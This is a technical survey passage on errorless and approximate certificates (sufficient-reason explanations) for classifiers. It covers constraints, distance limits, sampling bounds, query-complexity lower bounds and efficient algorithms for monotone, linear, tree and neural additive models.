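The usual argument for accepting exceptions is that people can't use long explanations. Koriche and colleagues give the example of an approved loan applicant whose errorless certificate has six conditions: age of the account, citizenship, income, debt-to-income ratio, length of credit history and time in employment. Income and debt-to-income ratio alone might have an error of only 2%. They argue that these two conditions and a statement of the error would serve most readers better.

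Their evidence comes mainly from psychology. They cite George Miller's 1956 finding that people can keep about seven items in short-term memory, and later work that puts the limit at four or five when the items interact. They also cite user studies that favour concise explanations. Izza and Marques-Silva took their target lengths of nine, seven and four features from Miller's "seven plus or minus two".

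The limits from psychology fit certificates only loosely. Miller's limit concerns what people can remember, but an applicant can reread a written explanation. The limit on interacting items applies when the effect of one item depends on another, but the conditions in a certificate are joined only by "and", so a reader can check them one by one. Checking the conditions is easier than understanding them, and someone who wants to predict the model's next decision has to do more than check. Still, it would be a mistake to treat seven as a threshold above which an explanation stops working.

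Bassan and colleagues call it a well-established principle that smaller explanations are easier to interpret. Most of the works they cite for it are about algorithms and computational complexity rather than readers. One exception, the user study of anchors by Ribeiro and colleagues, didn't include errorless certificates. An explanation with two conditions seems very likely to be easier to use than one with twelve. It is less clear whether two conditions are much better than four, which is closer to the differences measured on decision trees.

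But a short rule can mislead. Izza and Marques-Silva object that an explanation that fits both approved and declined applications "offers no insight" into why one of them was declined. This is too harsh as a general verdict. If 98 of every 100 people with a certain income and debt ratio get the loan, the rule is a good basis for a prediction. But it is wrong about what was enough for approval, because the other two people had the same income and debt ratio and were declined.

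The objection also applies to the explanations that Izza and Marques-Silva then compute, since any set with an error above zero fits inputs with both outputs. The advantage of these explanations over anchors is that their error is calculated exactly, not estimated from samples.

If the error is stated, as Koriche and colleagues suggest, the reader knows that there are exceptions but not where they are. In the ten-bit example, a reader might learn that the output is 0 for 99% of messages, whatever their bits, but wouldn't guess from this that changing any single bit of x* changes the output.

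### Leaving out impossible inputs

Some errorless certificates are long because they include conditions that only exclude inputs that can't exist. Dropping those conditions shortens the certificate and adds no exceptions among the inputs that can exist.

Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, worked out how to account for constraints on the possible inputs. Let K be the set of possible inputs. A set S of features is an errorless certificate under the constraint K if f(y) = f(x*) for every y in K that agrees with x* on S.

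Suppose our lender records a guarantor only for applicants who have a job. No applicant can then have a guarantor without a job, which leaves 12 of the 16 combinations. The applicant with no default, a low income, a job and a guarantor used to need the certificate {N, E, G}. Now {N, G} is enough, since having a guarantor implies having a job. This was the only applicant who needed three features, so C(f) falls from 3 to 2.

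A constraint can never make the smallest certificate longer, because any certificate that works for all completions also works for those the constraint allows. Some of its features may become unnecessary, which can make it much shorter. For example, if feature 1 implies all the others, a certificate that lists all n features with the value 1 shrinks to feature 1 alone.

Existing software can find these certificates if we first change the classifier f slightly, so that it gives every impossible input the same output as x*. We then look for ordinary certificates of the new function. Gorji and Rubin warn against treating impossible inputs as negative instead. A certificate for a positive output would then also have to prove that the input is possible, which makes it longer.

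One test of the method used a decision tree that predicts recovery after a head injury, trained on data from 6,945 patients. Each patient belongs to exactly one of seven age groups, which the data record as seven yes/no features. For one patient in the youngest group, an errorless certificate that ignores this constraint needs four features: "not in age group 6", "not in age group 7", and one feature each for motor response and pupils. With the constraint, "age group 1" replaces the first two, so three features are enough.

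The four-feature version, though, has the advantage of applying to patients in age groups 1 to 5, while the shorter one applies only to group 1. Gorji and Rubin see no general reason to prefer either. The difference in length also comes partly from how age is encoded. Both versions fix age, motor response and pupils, so they would have the same length if we counted age as a single feature.

A second test used finished games of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), where a tree predicts whether X has won. For a board with X in all three squares of the top row, Gorji and Rubin found eight minimal certificates without constraints, 11 with the rule that no square holds both symbols, and 46 with the further rule that players take turns and X starts. One of the 46 correctly certifies X's win from three empty squares and an O in a corner. With those three squares empty, the corner O can't be part of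 a line, so O would need four pieces to win. X would have at least four too, but only six squares are available. A certificate that relies on constraints can therefore be valid for reasons that a reader has to work out, and most people would rather be told that X has three in a row.

Somebody also has to supply the constraints. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, learn them from the training data. Their method treats a feature value, such as "married", as the output to predict. A solver then lists short if-then rules that predict it without error in the data. In an income dataset, one such rule is that every husband is married, so an explanation that lists education, marital status, occupation and "husband" can drop marital status.

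A rule may hold for all the training data and still fail for the next person. Yu and colleagues illustrate their method with six rows of data, and the rule that everyone who dropped out of school is male fits all six. A real dataset has far more rows, which eliminates most such accidental rules but not all. As a safeguard, Yu and colleagues report which rules an explanation relied on, so that a person can reject any that look wrong.

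A certificate that relies on a constraint is guaranteed to be exact only for inputs that satisfy the constraint. If the lender starts to accept guarantors for people without a job, {N, G} stops being a certificate, even though f hasn't changed. This risk is negligible when the constraint follows from how the data are encoded, as with the age groups.

Constraints can also make certificates harder to compute. Suppose a classifier outputs the value of one feature, and that feature is 1 in the instance being explained. The empty set is a certificate under the constraint exactly when no input that satisfies the constraint has a 0 there. If the constraint is an arbitrary logical formula, checking this means solving the satisfiability problem, which is to determine whether any combination of values makes a formula true. No known method solves this problem efficiently in all cases, so even a trivial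 classifier can be hard to explain if the description of realistic inputs is complicated. The same difficulty arises when a second machine-learned model is used to determine which inputs are realistic, because a verifier must then analyze both models. Simple constraints, such as "exactly one age group", add little work.

### Staying close to the instance

Another way to shorten a certificate is to let the free features move only a limited distance from their values in the instance. In the version of Izza and colleagues (2024), a set S is a certificate within distance r if

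f(y) = f(x*) for every y that agrees with x* on S and lies within distance r of x*.

For yes/no features, the natural distance is the number of features that differ. For the loan applicant who has all four features, {N} is a certificate if at most one feature may change, because losing the high income, the job or the guarantor alone doesn't change the approval. If two may change, {N} fails, because an applicant who loses both the income and the job is denied. We then need {N, I}, the same as when any number of features may change.

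Limiting how far features can change helps more when they are numerical, because they could otherwise take absurd values. Izza and colleagues describe a classifier that outputs 1 if x₁ is between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃. At the instance (1, 1, 1), the only errorless certificate fixes all three features, since a huge x₂ or x₃ would change the output. If the changes to the features can total at most 1, fixing x₁ is enough, because x₂ + x₃ can then be at most 3.

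Distance limits and error tolerances shorten different explanations, because a tolerance allows rare exceptions even if they are close to the instance, while a distance limit allows faraway exceptions even if they are common. The table gives the size of the smallest set that meets each requirement in our two examples.

| Requirement | Ten-bit message without errors | Loan applicant with all four features |
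|---|---|---|
| No exceptions | 10 | 2 |
| At most 5% exceptions, all inputs equally likely | 0 | 2 |
| No exceptions among inputs that differ in at most one feature | 10 | 1 |

A certificate for distance r also works for every smaller distance, so the smallest certificate can only stay the same size or grow as r increases. If r is so small that the output never changes within it, the empty set is a certificate. An empty certificate means that the model is stable around the instance, but it doesn't identify any features. The length of a distance-restricted explanation therefore depends partly on the choice of r.

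This approach is popular because it reduces finding a certificate to a problem for which good software already exists. Many verifiers look for adversarial examples, which are inputs close to a given one that get a different output. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) shows that any such tool can compute distance-restricted explanations if it reports only real adversarial examples, always finds one when one exists, and allows some features to stay fixed. The procedure again drops features one at a time, calling the tool once per feature. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) concludes that, apart from the repeated calls, computing an explanation is no harder than deciding whether adversarial examples exist.

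Query access is enough when the features are yes/no and only a small number of them may differ. An instance with 100 features has only 5,050 neighbours that differ from it in one or two features, so an auditor can try them all.

Izza and colleagues tested the approach on neural networks that recognise handwritten digits and traffic signs, using 25 images per network. Depending on the network, the average explanation contained from 15% of the pixels (116 of 784) to 44% (447 of 1,024). Testing one pixel at a time took about a minute per image for the fastest networks and more than four hours for the two largest. A parallel version on 60 processor cores cut this to 74–86 minutes for the largest networks. Even the shortest of these explanations far exceeds a limit of seven items, although people see pixels as a picture, not a list.

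The distances were also small. For the digits, r was between 0.003 and 0.15 for each pixel, where brightness normally ranges from 0 to 1. A certificate of this kind guarantees that slight changes to the other pixels won't change the network's classification, but it doesn't cover erasing those pixels or replacing them with pixels from a different image.

This is a bigger concession than leaving out impossible inputs, because many inputs beyond the distance limit exist. In the loan example, {N} is a certificate within distance 1 even though the lender denies three of its eight completions. The inputs within the limit may also include impossible ones unless we add a constraint to exclude them, which the definition of Izza and colleagues allows. And for data that mix incomes, ages and job types, somebody has to decide how many dollars of income count as much as a year of age, and that choice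 affects which certificates are valid.

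## Why can sampling not establish an errorless certificate?

Someone who can query a model but not inspect it can test a proposed certificate by generating random completions and checking whether any gets a different output. A single exception refutes the certificate, but a long run without exceptions is harder to interpret because it still covers only a tiny part of the completions.

### What a clean run proves

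Suppose a fraction ε of the completions are exceptions. The probability that N random completions include none of them is (1 − ε)^N, or about e^(−εN), which falls to 5% when εN is about 3. After N clean completions we can therefore say with 95% confidence that

error ≤ 3/N

because with any larger error, a clean run would have had a probability below 5%.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications. If a complication didn't occur in 300 patients, its true rate may still be as high as 1%.

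For certificates, even a small 3/N bound can allow a huge number of exceptions. A set that leaves 100 features free has 2^100 completions, about 1.3 × 10^30. A million clean samples bring the bound down to 0.0003%, which still allows about 4 × 10^24 exceptions. To rule out even one exception by sampling, we would need three times as many samples as there are completions. Trying every completion would be quicker, but at a billion queries per second it would still take about 40 trillion years.

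*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) uses this kind of test to certify "hard stability", which means that no allowed change to the features selected by an explanation alters the model's output. If every sampled change leaves the output unchanged, then with confidence at least 1 − δ, a random change alters it with probability at most ε. The number of samples depends only on ε and δ, so the test is practical for large models. But it gives an ε-error guarantee, which is weaker than hard stability as defined.

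Another response is to make the sample part of the definition. In *The Explanation Game* (2025), a sample-based explanation is a set of features with no exception among the inputs in a given sample, such as the training data. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the same definition for black-box models. These explanations are fast to compute and correct for the sample, but they are guaranteed to match errorless certificates only if the sample contains every possible input. For the loan applicant with all four features, {N} has three exceptions among its eight completions. If the lender's files contain none of these three kinds of applicant, {N} still counts as a sample-based explanation.

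### A lock with a million switches

An algorithm could improve on random completions by choosing each query based on the earlier answers. But Blanc and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary models, even the best such algorithm needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with k, the bound on certificate complexity.

Their proof uses a model whose output differs only in a small, hidden region of inputs. The model is like a lock with n switches, of which only k matter. The lock opens (f = 1) when all k secret switches are in their required positions, up or down, and otherwise stays shut (f = 0). We choose the secret switches and their required positions at random. The instance x* has all n switches up, and the algorithm must return at most ℓ switches that certify the output.

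An open setting needs a certificate of k switches, while a shut one needs only a single secret switch that is in the wrong position, so C(f) = k. The instance is almost certainly shut, so any one secret switch that would have to be down for the lock to open is a certificate. The algorithm may even be given the fact that f is such a lock, but it is not given which switches matter.

We start with an algorithm that makes no random choices. As long as every answer is "shut", its queries are the same for every lock, so we can list all q of them in advance. Any one setting opens a randomly chosen lock with probability 2^(−k), because it must match k random positions. The probability that at least one of the q queries opens the lock is therefore at most q/2^k.

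If none does, the algorithm has received the same answers that it would get from almost any other lock, and it returns the same ℓ switches for all of them. This set can be a certificate only if it contains at least one secret switch. Each of the k secret switches is in the set with probability ℓ/n, so the probability that any of them is in it is at most kℓ/n. Together,

probability of success ≤ q/2^k + kℓ/n

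An algorithm can't beat the bound by making random choices. A randomised algorithm is equivalent to a deterministic algorithm chosen at random, and since the bound holds for every deterministic algorithm, it also holds for their average. So for every algorithm there is at least one lock on which it does no better than the bound.

With n = 1,000,000 switches, k = ℓ = 30 and a million queries, the first term of the bound is 1,000,000/2^30, or about 0.093%, and the second is 900/1,000,000, or 0.09%. So the algorithm succeeds less than 0.2% of the time. Raising the bound to 10% would take more than 100 million queries.

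An ε-error certificate for the same instance requires no queries, because the empty set has an error of about one in a billion. Long errorless certificates also take few queries to find. If we pick 100,000 switches at random, the set is a certificate with a probability of about 79%, because it probably contains a secret switch that would have to be down. The second term of the bound reflects this by growing with ℓ. But the algorithm needs many queries to find a certificate that is both short and errorless.

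The theorem doesn't show that typical models are this hard to explain, and nobody trains a model to behave like a lock. But even after a million answers of "shut", an algorithm can't distinguish a lock from a model that always outputs 0, so a guarantee for every model has to cover locks too. Algorithms can do far better when the model is known to have some structure, such as being monotone.

### When a small enough error is zero

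A promise that the certificate complexity C(f) is at most k also helps, because any set S that is not a certificate then has an error of at least 2^(−k) when all completions are equally likely.

Suppose S is not a certificate for x*. Then some completion y of S has a different output from x*. By the promise, y has a certificate T of at most k features, so every input that agrees with y on T has the same output as y. All completions of S already agree with y on any features that T shares with S. At most k features of T are still free, so at least a fraction 2^(−k) of the completions agree with y on all of T and therefore have a different output from x*.

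An error below 2^(−k) must therefore be zero. For the loan rule, C(f) = 3, so every set that is not a certificate has an error of at least 1/8. Any set that passes at a 5% tolerance is therefore errorless. This is no longer guaranteed once C(f) reaches 5, because 2^(−5) is about 3%.

The promise has to cover all instances because the proof uses the certificate of the exception y, not that of x*. The lock shows why a small certificate for x* alone is not enough, since the all-up setting has a certificate of one switch, but exceptions to the empty set are as rare as one in 2^30. Equal weights also matter, because the set {N, E} is not a certificate, yet its error was only 5% when nine applicants in ten had a high income.

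With such a promise, sampling can establish an errorless certificate. If S is not a certificate, the probability that m random completions include no exception is at most (1 − 2^(−k))^m. The table gives the number of completions without an exception needed to reduce this bound to one in a million.

| Promise | Smallest possible error of a set that is not a certificate | Clean completions needed |
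|---|---|---|
| C(f) ≤ 3 | 12.5% | 104 |
| C(f) ≤ 10 | 0.1% | about 14,000 |
| C(f) ≤ 20 | 1 in a million | about 14 million |
| C(f) ≤ 30 | 1 in a billion | about 15 billion |
| C(f) ≤ 60 | 1 in 10^18 | about 1.6 × 10^19 |

An auditor who knows that a model is a decision tree of depth ten can use the second row without seeing the tree, because the features tested along any path form a certificate of size at most ten. For most other models, the auditor would have to trust the stated value of k. Queries can't easily confirm it, since a lock with 60 secret switches gives the same answers as a model with C(f) = 0 until a query happens to open it.

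### Learning from random examples

The table covers testing one set, but an algorithm must also find the right set. Blanc and colleagues describe a method that uses only random examples (uniformly random inputs with their outputs). It lists every set of k features, crosses out a set when some example agrees with x* on that set but has a different output, and returns any set that is left. The method never crosses out a true certificate. Blanc and colleagues state that about 2^k · k · log n examples are enough to cross out all the other sets with high probability, which would match the lower bound up to the factor k · log n.

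The proof has a gap, however. It says that a random example eliminates a false certificate with probability at least 2^(−k). But the example must be a completion of the set, which has probability 2^(−k), and also an exception. The promise guarantees only that at least a 2^(−k) fraction of completions are exceptions, so the guaranteed probability is 4^(−k), and the argument supports a bound of about 4^k · k · log n. For the lock with a million switches, this is about 5 × 10^20 examples instead of 4 × 10^11.

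For locks, at least, a better method brings the number of samples back to roughly 2^k. About 30 of 32 billion random settings open the lock, and the secret switches are almost certainly the only ones in the same position in all of those 30. Query access reduces the number further. It takes about a billion random queries to open the lock once. From that setting, we can flip a block of switches, see whether the lock shuts, and keep halving the block, which locates each secret switch in about 20 queries. Locating all 30 takes about 600 queries, so nearly all the queries go to finding the first exception.

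Someone who can't choose the inputs has difficulty finding a certificate even if the model is monotone. Suppose the lock opens exactly when all 30 secret switches are up. Raising a switch can then never shut the lock, so the model is monotone, and the instance with all switches up is open. Its certificates are the sets that contain all 30 secret switches. With query access, we can find the secret switches by lowering one switch at a time, which takes a million queries, and faster algorithms exist.

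A million random examples reveal almost nothing by comparison. Each has about half a million switches down, so if the lock stays shut, we learn only that at least one of those switches is secret. The probability that any of the examples opens the lock is below 0.1%, and if none does, they rule out hardly any choice of 30 switches. Blanc and colleagues prove that the number of random examples must grow like 2^k for monotone models, even if the algorithm is allowed to return a set much larger than k, up to a small constant fraction of all the features.

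People outside a company can often see its past decisions but can't submit invented cases. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study an auditor who receives a random sample of cases with the model's outputs and explanations. The auditor wants to know how many explanations have an error above some threshold, which is a more modest aim than showing that they have no error. Each explanation applies to some region of inputs, and the auditor can check it only against other sampled cases in that region. The smaller the regions, the more cases the auditor needs.

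With many features, the regions are often so small that checking them would take a prohibitive number of cases. If inputs are uniformly random, a certificate with 30 features covers about one in a billion inputs, so a record of a million decisions probably contains no second case to check it against. Real cases are more clustered, which helps somewhat. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that users who pool their decisions and explanations can't audit a complex model, and that a third-party auditor needs greater access, for example to the model's parameters or training data.

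### Exceptions and failed runs

The probability that a randomized algorithm fails is easy to confuse with the error of a certificate. Kayal, Laplante and colleagues (2026), in *Certification complexity of Boolean functions*, define certification as a task in which the two are distinct. The function f and an instance z are public. An algorithm reads the features of an unknown input x one at a time, and it must accept if x = z and reject if f(x) ≠ f(z). For any other input, it may give either answer. The algorithm's complexity is the number of features it reads, whereas the lock example counted the number of times it ran the model.

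Without random choices, the algorithm needs to read exactly C(f) features for the hardest z. The features it reads before accepting z must form an errorless certificate. Otherwise, some input with the same values for those features would have a different output, and the algorithm would wrongly accept it too. Kayal and colleagues show that random choices don't reduce the number of features needed, even on average, if the algorithm must always be right. If it may be wrong with probability up to 1/3, the number needed is a different quantity, the randomised certificate complexity.

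For example, suppose a motion needs at least 50 of 100 votes to pass, and in z everybody votes "no". An errorless certificate for the motion's defeat needs 51 "no" votes. To check an unknown set of ballots, we could instead read 20 at random and conclude that the motion failed if all 20 are "no". If the motion passed, at least half of the ballots are "yes", so the probability of wrongly concluding that it failed is below one in a million.

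The 20 ballots we read are not an errorless certificate, because the other 80 could contain 50 or more "yes" votes. If every way of filling in those 80 is equally likely, the probability of this is just under 2%. The one-in-a-million failure probability is calculated over our choice of which ballots to read, with all the votes fixed, while the 2% is calculated over the possible votes on the unread ballots, with our choice fixed.

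Blanc and colleagues' algorithm for monotone models succeeds "with high probability", meaning that it fails with probability at most 1/poly(n), or one divided by some power of the number of features. This is a failure probability, like the one in a million above. When the algorithm succeeds, its certificate has no exceptions.

Running an algorithm repeatedly can reduce the chance that it fails to find an errorless certificate, but it doesn't reduce the exceptions that an ε-error certificate allows. Suppose an algorithm returns an errorless certificate with probability 99%. We can run it twice, independently, and combine the two sets of features. An errorless certificate stays errorless when features are added, so the combined set fails only if both runs fail, which has a probability of one in 10,000. The combined explanation can be up to twice as long. Combining two ε-error certificates doesn't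 guarantee another ε-error certificate, as the ten-bit message showed.

The sampling bound contains both probabilities. The 95% confidence accounts for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample, and 3/N bounds the proportion of exceptions that may remain. If we know that C(f) is at most k, drawing enough samples reduces the second to exactly zero, but the chance of an unrepresentative sample remains. A verifier that reads the model can eliminate that chance too, though this requires computation of its own.

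## For which models can errorless certificates be found efficiently?

For arbitrary models, the number of queries needed to find a short errorless certificate can grow exponentially with C(f). It grows far more slowly for monotone models, where about 630 queries are enough with a million features and C(f) = 30. If a model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, someone who can read the model can find the smallest certificate by sorting these contributions.

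### What monotonicity provides

Suppose f is monotone and f(x*) = 1. Features that are 0 in x* never need to be in the certificate, because changing them to 1 can't lower the output. To check whether a set S of the other features is a certificate, we set the features in S to 1 and all others to 0, then query f once, as in Angluin's method. S is a certificate exactly when the output is 1. The case f(x*) = 0 works the same way with 0 and 1 swapped, so the rest of this discussion assumes f(x*) = 1.

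Monotonicity also ensures that every minimal certificate has length at most C(f). Let S be a minimal certificate, and let z be the input in which only the features in S are 1, so f(z) = 1. Changing any feature of S to 0 in z must flip the output, because otherwise the remaining features would pass the one-query check and S would not be minimal. Every certificate for z must therefore contain all of S, so |S| = C(f, z) ≤ C(f).

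In the loan example, where f = N and (I or (E and G)), the set {N, E, G} is a minimal certificate for the applicant who has all four features. The input z is then the applicant with a clean record, a job and a guarantor but a low income. Of the sixteen possible applicants, only this one needs a certificate of size 3.

The proof fails without monotonicity, because each feature of S may then matter at a different completion, and there may be no single input at which they all matter.

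The one-query check also requires the model to be monotone everywhere. Suppose a bug makes the lender's software deny applicants who have a clean record, a high income and a guarantor but no job. The set {N, I} still passes the check, because an applicant with only these two features gets the loan, but the software denies one of its four completions. An auditor who wants an errorless certificate therefore needs a reason to believe the model is monotone, such as how the lender built it.

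### Trimming, and why it needs about n queries

Angluin's algorithm, which trims the instance's features one at a time with the one-query check, needs at most n queries.

Blanc and colleagues show that no local search can do much better than this. They define a local search as an algorithm that first queries x* and then queries only inputs that differ in one feature from an earlier query. Trimming fits this definition.

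For the proof, suppose that f simply outputs the value of one secret feature, so that C(f) = 1, and that all n features are 1 in the instance. Each query after the first can set at most one new feature to 0. After q queries, the algorithm has therefore tested at most q − 1 features, and unless the secret feature is among them, every answer so far has been 1. If the algorithm then returns ℓ features,

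probability of success ≤ (ℓ + q − 1)/n

With a million features, a local search that makes 100,000 queries and returns one feature has at most a 10% chance of returning the secret one. An algorithm that can change many features at once finds it in about 20 queries by repeated halving.

### The 2022 method

Blanc and colleagues designed an algorithm that starts with no features and adds important ones, measuring importance by influence, the probability that changing a feature changes the output on a random input. The 2021 algorithm also added features by a similar measure, but it drew its inputs uniformly, which can hide the features that matter.

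Take the monotone lock again, which opens when 30 secret switches out of a million are up. Uniformly random settings almost never open it, so in any realistic sample, flipping a switch appears to have no effect. But if we put each switch up with probability 0.977, the lock opens about half the time, because 0.977^30 is about 1/2. Flipping a secret switch then changes the output 51% of the time, while flipping any other switch never does.

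The probability at which a monotone function outputs 1 half the time is its critical probability. The algorithm uses it as follows:

1. Estimate the critical probability p of f.
2. Draw random inputs in which each feature is 1 with probability p, and use them to find the most influential feature.
3. Fix this feature at 0 if p is at least 1/2, and at 1 otherwise.
4. Repeat with the function that remains until its output is constant.

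A function with a high critical probability outputs 1 only when most features are 1. Fixing influential features at 0 raises the critical probability further, until the function always outputs 0. Blanc and colleagues prove that each step raises it by at least the order of 1/k³, where k is the bound on C(f). Their proof uses a 2005 inequality by O'Donnell, Saks, Schramm and Servedio, which implies that some feature is influential enough. The loop therefore ends after on the order of k³ steps.

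The fixed features are a certificate, but not necessarily for x*, which may have different values for them. The algorithm therefore sets these features to their values in x* and runs the loop again on the remaining features. A certificate for the output 1 and a certificate for the output 0 always share a feature, since otherwise some input would contain both. So each time the loop finds a certificate for one output, setting its features removes at least one feature from every certificate for the other output. After at most 2k rounds, the remaining features can't change the output, and trimming cuts the collected features to at most k.

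For the loan applicant with all four features, the first critical probability is about 0.64 and N has the most influence. Fixing N at 0 makes every output a denial, so the first certificate is {N}, which doesn't fit this applicant. We set N to 1, its value for this applicant, which leaves "I or (E and G)", with a critical probability of about 0.40. The most influential feature is now I, and fixing it at 1 makes every output an approval. The applicant has a high income, so the search ends with {N, I}.

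The total number of queries is of order k⁸ log n. For a fixed k, this grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, which no local search can achieve. But with k = 30 and a million features, k⁸ log₂ n is about 1.3 × 10^13, while trimming needs at most a million queries. If we ignore constant factors, the new method needs fewer queries than trimming on a million features only for k up to 3.

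### Binary search

Blanc and colleagues also proved that any algorithm needs on the order of k log n queries, but they left open the gap between this and k⁸ log n. Gupta and Manoj's *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions* (2022) closed the gap with a much simpler algorithm that makes no random choices and doesn't need to know k.

1. List the features that are 1 in the instance, in any order, and start with an empty set A.
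2. Find the shortest initial part of the list that is a certificate together with A. Add its last feature to A.
3. Delete that feature and everything after it from the list.
4. Stop if A is a certificate. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Step 2 can use binary search because a certificate remains a certificate when features are added. We test the first half of the list, then the first quarter or first three quarters depending on the result, and so on.

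The next table follows the algorithm for the applicant with all four features, using the order E, G, I, N.

| Round | A at the start | Shortest part of the list that suffices with A | Feature added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | E, G, I, N | N |
| 2 | N | E, G | G |
| 3 | N, G | E | E |

The result is {N, G, E}, which has C(f) = 3 features, although {N, I} would have been enough. If feature I comes first in the list, the algorithm finds {N, I} after two rounds.

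The final set is always minimal. When the algorithm adds a feature to A, the features already in A and those earlier on the list don't yet form a certificate. All later additions come from those earlier features, so the final set would not be a certificate without the added feature. The final set therefore has at most C(f) features, and the algorithm runs for at most C(f) rounds.

The algorithm returns the same set that trimming would return if it tried to drop features from the end of the list to the start, but binary search skips most of the queries. The order of the list gives the user some control over the explanation, because the algorithm drops features near the end first. A lender could start the list with the features that applicants understand best.

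Each round takes at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ queries for the search and one more to test A. With a million features and C(f) = 30, the total is at most 30 × (20 + 1) = 630 queries.

Hardly any improvement is possible. For the lock that opens when 30 secret switches are up, the secret switches could be any 30 of the million. Since q yes/no queries can lead to at most 2^q different results, an algorithm that finds the right 30 at least half the time needs about 490 queries.

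Gupta and Manoj extend the method to monotone models that output a number, such as a credit score. They run it once to certify that the score can't fall below its current value and once to certify that it can't rise above that value. Together, the two resulting sets of features fix the score and contain at most 2C(f) features.

All these results depend on monotonicity. In 2022, Gupta and Manoj described the gap between the best known algorithm and the lower bound for arbitrary models as open.

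### Finding the smallest certificate can still take exhaustive search

The binary search guarantees a certificate of at most C(f) features, but the instance may have a much smaller one. Gupta and Manoj prove that finding the smallest certificate can take about half as many queries as there are feature sets of that size, even for monotone models.

Their proof uses a model defined by a hidden set P of k features. The model outputs 0 if fewer than k features are 1, and 1 if more than k are. If exactly k features are 1, it outputs 1 only if they are the features in P. This model is monotone, and for the instance in which all features are 1, P is the only certificate of size k.

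Queries with more or fewer than k features set to 1 reveal nothing about P, because their outputs are the same for every choice of P. A query with exactly k features set to 1 tests a single candidate. For any algorithm, there is therefore some P that it needs at least

½ × (n choose k)

queries to find with a probability of at least one half. Trying every set of k features takes only about twice as many, so no cleverer search can help much in the worst case.

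With 20 features and k = 10, there are 184,756 candidates, so the bound is 92,378 queries. But any 11 features are a certificate for this instance, and the binary search finds one with at most 11 features in no more than 66 queries. The roughly 92,000 additional queries shorten the certificate by at most one feature.

Exhaustive search is feasible when the smallest certificate is very short. For example, there are only 161,700 ways to choose three features out of 100, and checking each one takes one query if the model is monotone.

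### Linear classifiers and decision trees

Reading the model can make the smallest certificate easy to find. A linear classifier gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features that are 1, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. The loan rule happens to be of this kind:

approve if 3N + 2I + E + G ≥ 5

The applicant with all four features has seven points, two more than necessary. If we leave a feature free, the applicant may lose the points for it, so a set is a certificate exactly when the features outside it are worth at most two points in total. To leave out as many features as possible, we start with those worth the fewest points. We can leave out E and G, which are worth one point each, but not I as well, because the applicant could then lose four points. The smallest certificate is therefore {N, I}.

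This method always works for linear classifiers. If a certificate leaves out a feature that could lower the total more than one it keeps, we can swap the two without increasing the possible loss. Weights can also be negative, in which case leaving out a feature whose value is 0 adds to the possible loss, because changing it to 1 would lower the total.

For a decision tree, the features tested on the instance's path form an errorless certificate, though often not a minimal one. Another set of features S is a certificate exactly when the path to every leaf with a different output conflicts with the instance on at least one feature in S. Checking this takes one pass through the tree, so we can quickly find a minimal certificate by starting with the features on the instance's path and removing, one at a time, those that aren't needed.

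Suppose a tree for the loan rule checks N, I, E and G in that order and has three leaves that deny the loan. For an applicant with all four features, the path to the first leaf conflicts only on N, the second on I and E, and the third on I and G. A certificate needs at least one feature from each of these groups, so the smallest is {N, I}. Finding the smallest certificate is easy here but can be hard for a large tree.

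### Neural additive models

Linear classifiers are often too simple, because the effect of a feature such as age may rise and then fall. A neural additive model replaces each weight with a small neural network that reads a single feature:

total = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here b is a constant, and the model outputs 1 if the total is at least 0. Each fᵢ can have almost any shape, but each network reads only one feature.

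*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find the smallest certificates for these models. The method builds on the sorting method that Barceló and colleagues used in 2020 for linear classifiers with yes/no features. Leaving a feature free can lower the total by at most the difference between the feature's current contribution and its lowest possible contribution. Together, the features outside the certificate must not be able to lower the total by more than the amount by which it currently exceeds 0.

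The new difficulty is finding the lowest contribution, because computing the exact minimum of a neural network is usually infeasible. But sorting the features requires only bounds. The algorithm has two stages:

1. For each feature, a verifier checks whether the contribution can fall below some value. Each answer halves the range that contains the lowest contribution. The algorithm does this for all features in parallel and stops when the ranges for the possible losses no longer overlap, which puts the features in order.
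2. A binary search finds the smallest number of features, taken from the most costly down, that is enough to fix the output. The verifier checks the whole model at each step.

The second stage needs about log₂ n checks of the whole model, while trimming needs n. The first stage needs more checks, but each involves only one small network. Near-ties between features slow this stage down, because the algorithm needs very narrow ranges to separate them. In the worst case, the number of steps is proportional to the size of the model's description.

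Bassan and colleagues compare monotone and additive networks. For monotone networks, checking a certificate is easy but finding the smallest one is hard. Checking is harder for additive networks, but their additive structure makes the smallest certificate easier to find.

They compared their algorithm with trimming on three datasets, using the same verifier for both. They ran trimming with the features either in a fixed order or ordered by how sensitive the output is to each. The table shows the average number of features and average time per explanation.

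| Dataset | Smallest certificate | Trimming, fixed order | Trimming, by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 (36 s) | 16.6 (635 s) | 16.3 (637 s) |
| Credit | 3.8 (133 s) | 12.4 (474 s) | 3.8 (408 s) |
| HELOC (home equity loans) | 5.6 (318 s) | 15.6 (146 s) | 9.5 (250 s) |

The difference in length is large on two of the datasets. On the credit data, trimming in a good order does almost as well but takes three times as long. But on HELOC, the new algorithm is slower.

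Bassan and colleagues also replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This cut the time to between five and seven seconds, but the verifier confirmed only 31% of the resulting explanations on the credit data and 25% on HELOC. These rates are surprisingly low given how densely 1,000 samples cover the range of a single feature. The search probably magnifies small errors, since it leaves out as many features as it can and may use up nearly all of the margin.

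These certificates are distance-restricted, so they may have exceptions further away from the instance.

### When features interact

An additive model can't represent a rule in which a guarantor matters only for applicants who have a job. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study models that add up the outputs of networks, each of which reads a small group of features. The order of such a model is the size of its largest group. For example, we can write the loan rule as a model of order 3 that starts at −½, adds one point if N and I both hold, adds another if N, E and G all hold, and approves if the total is positive.

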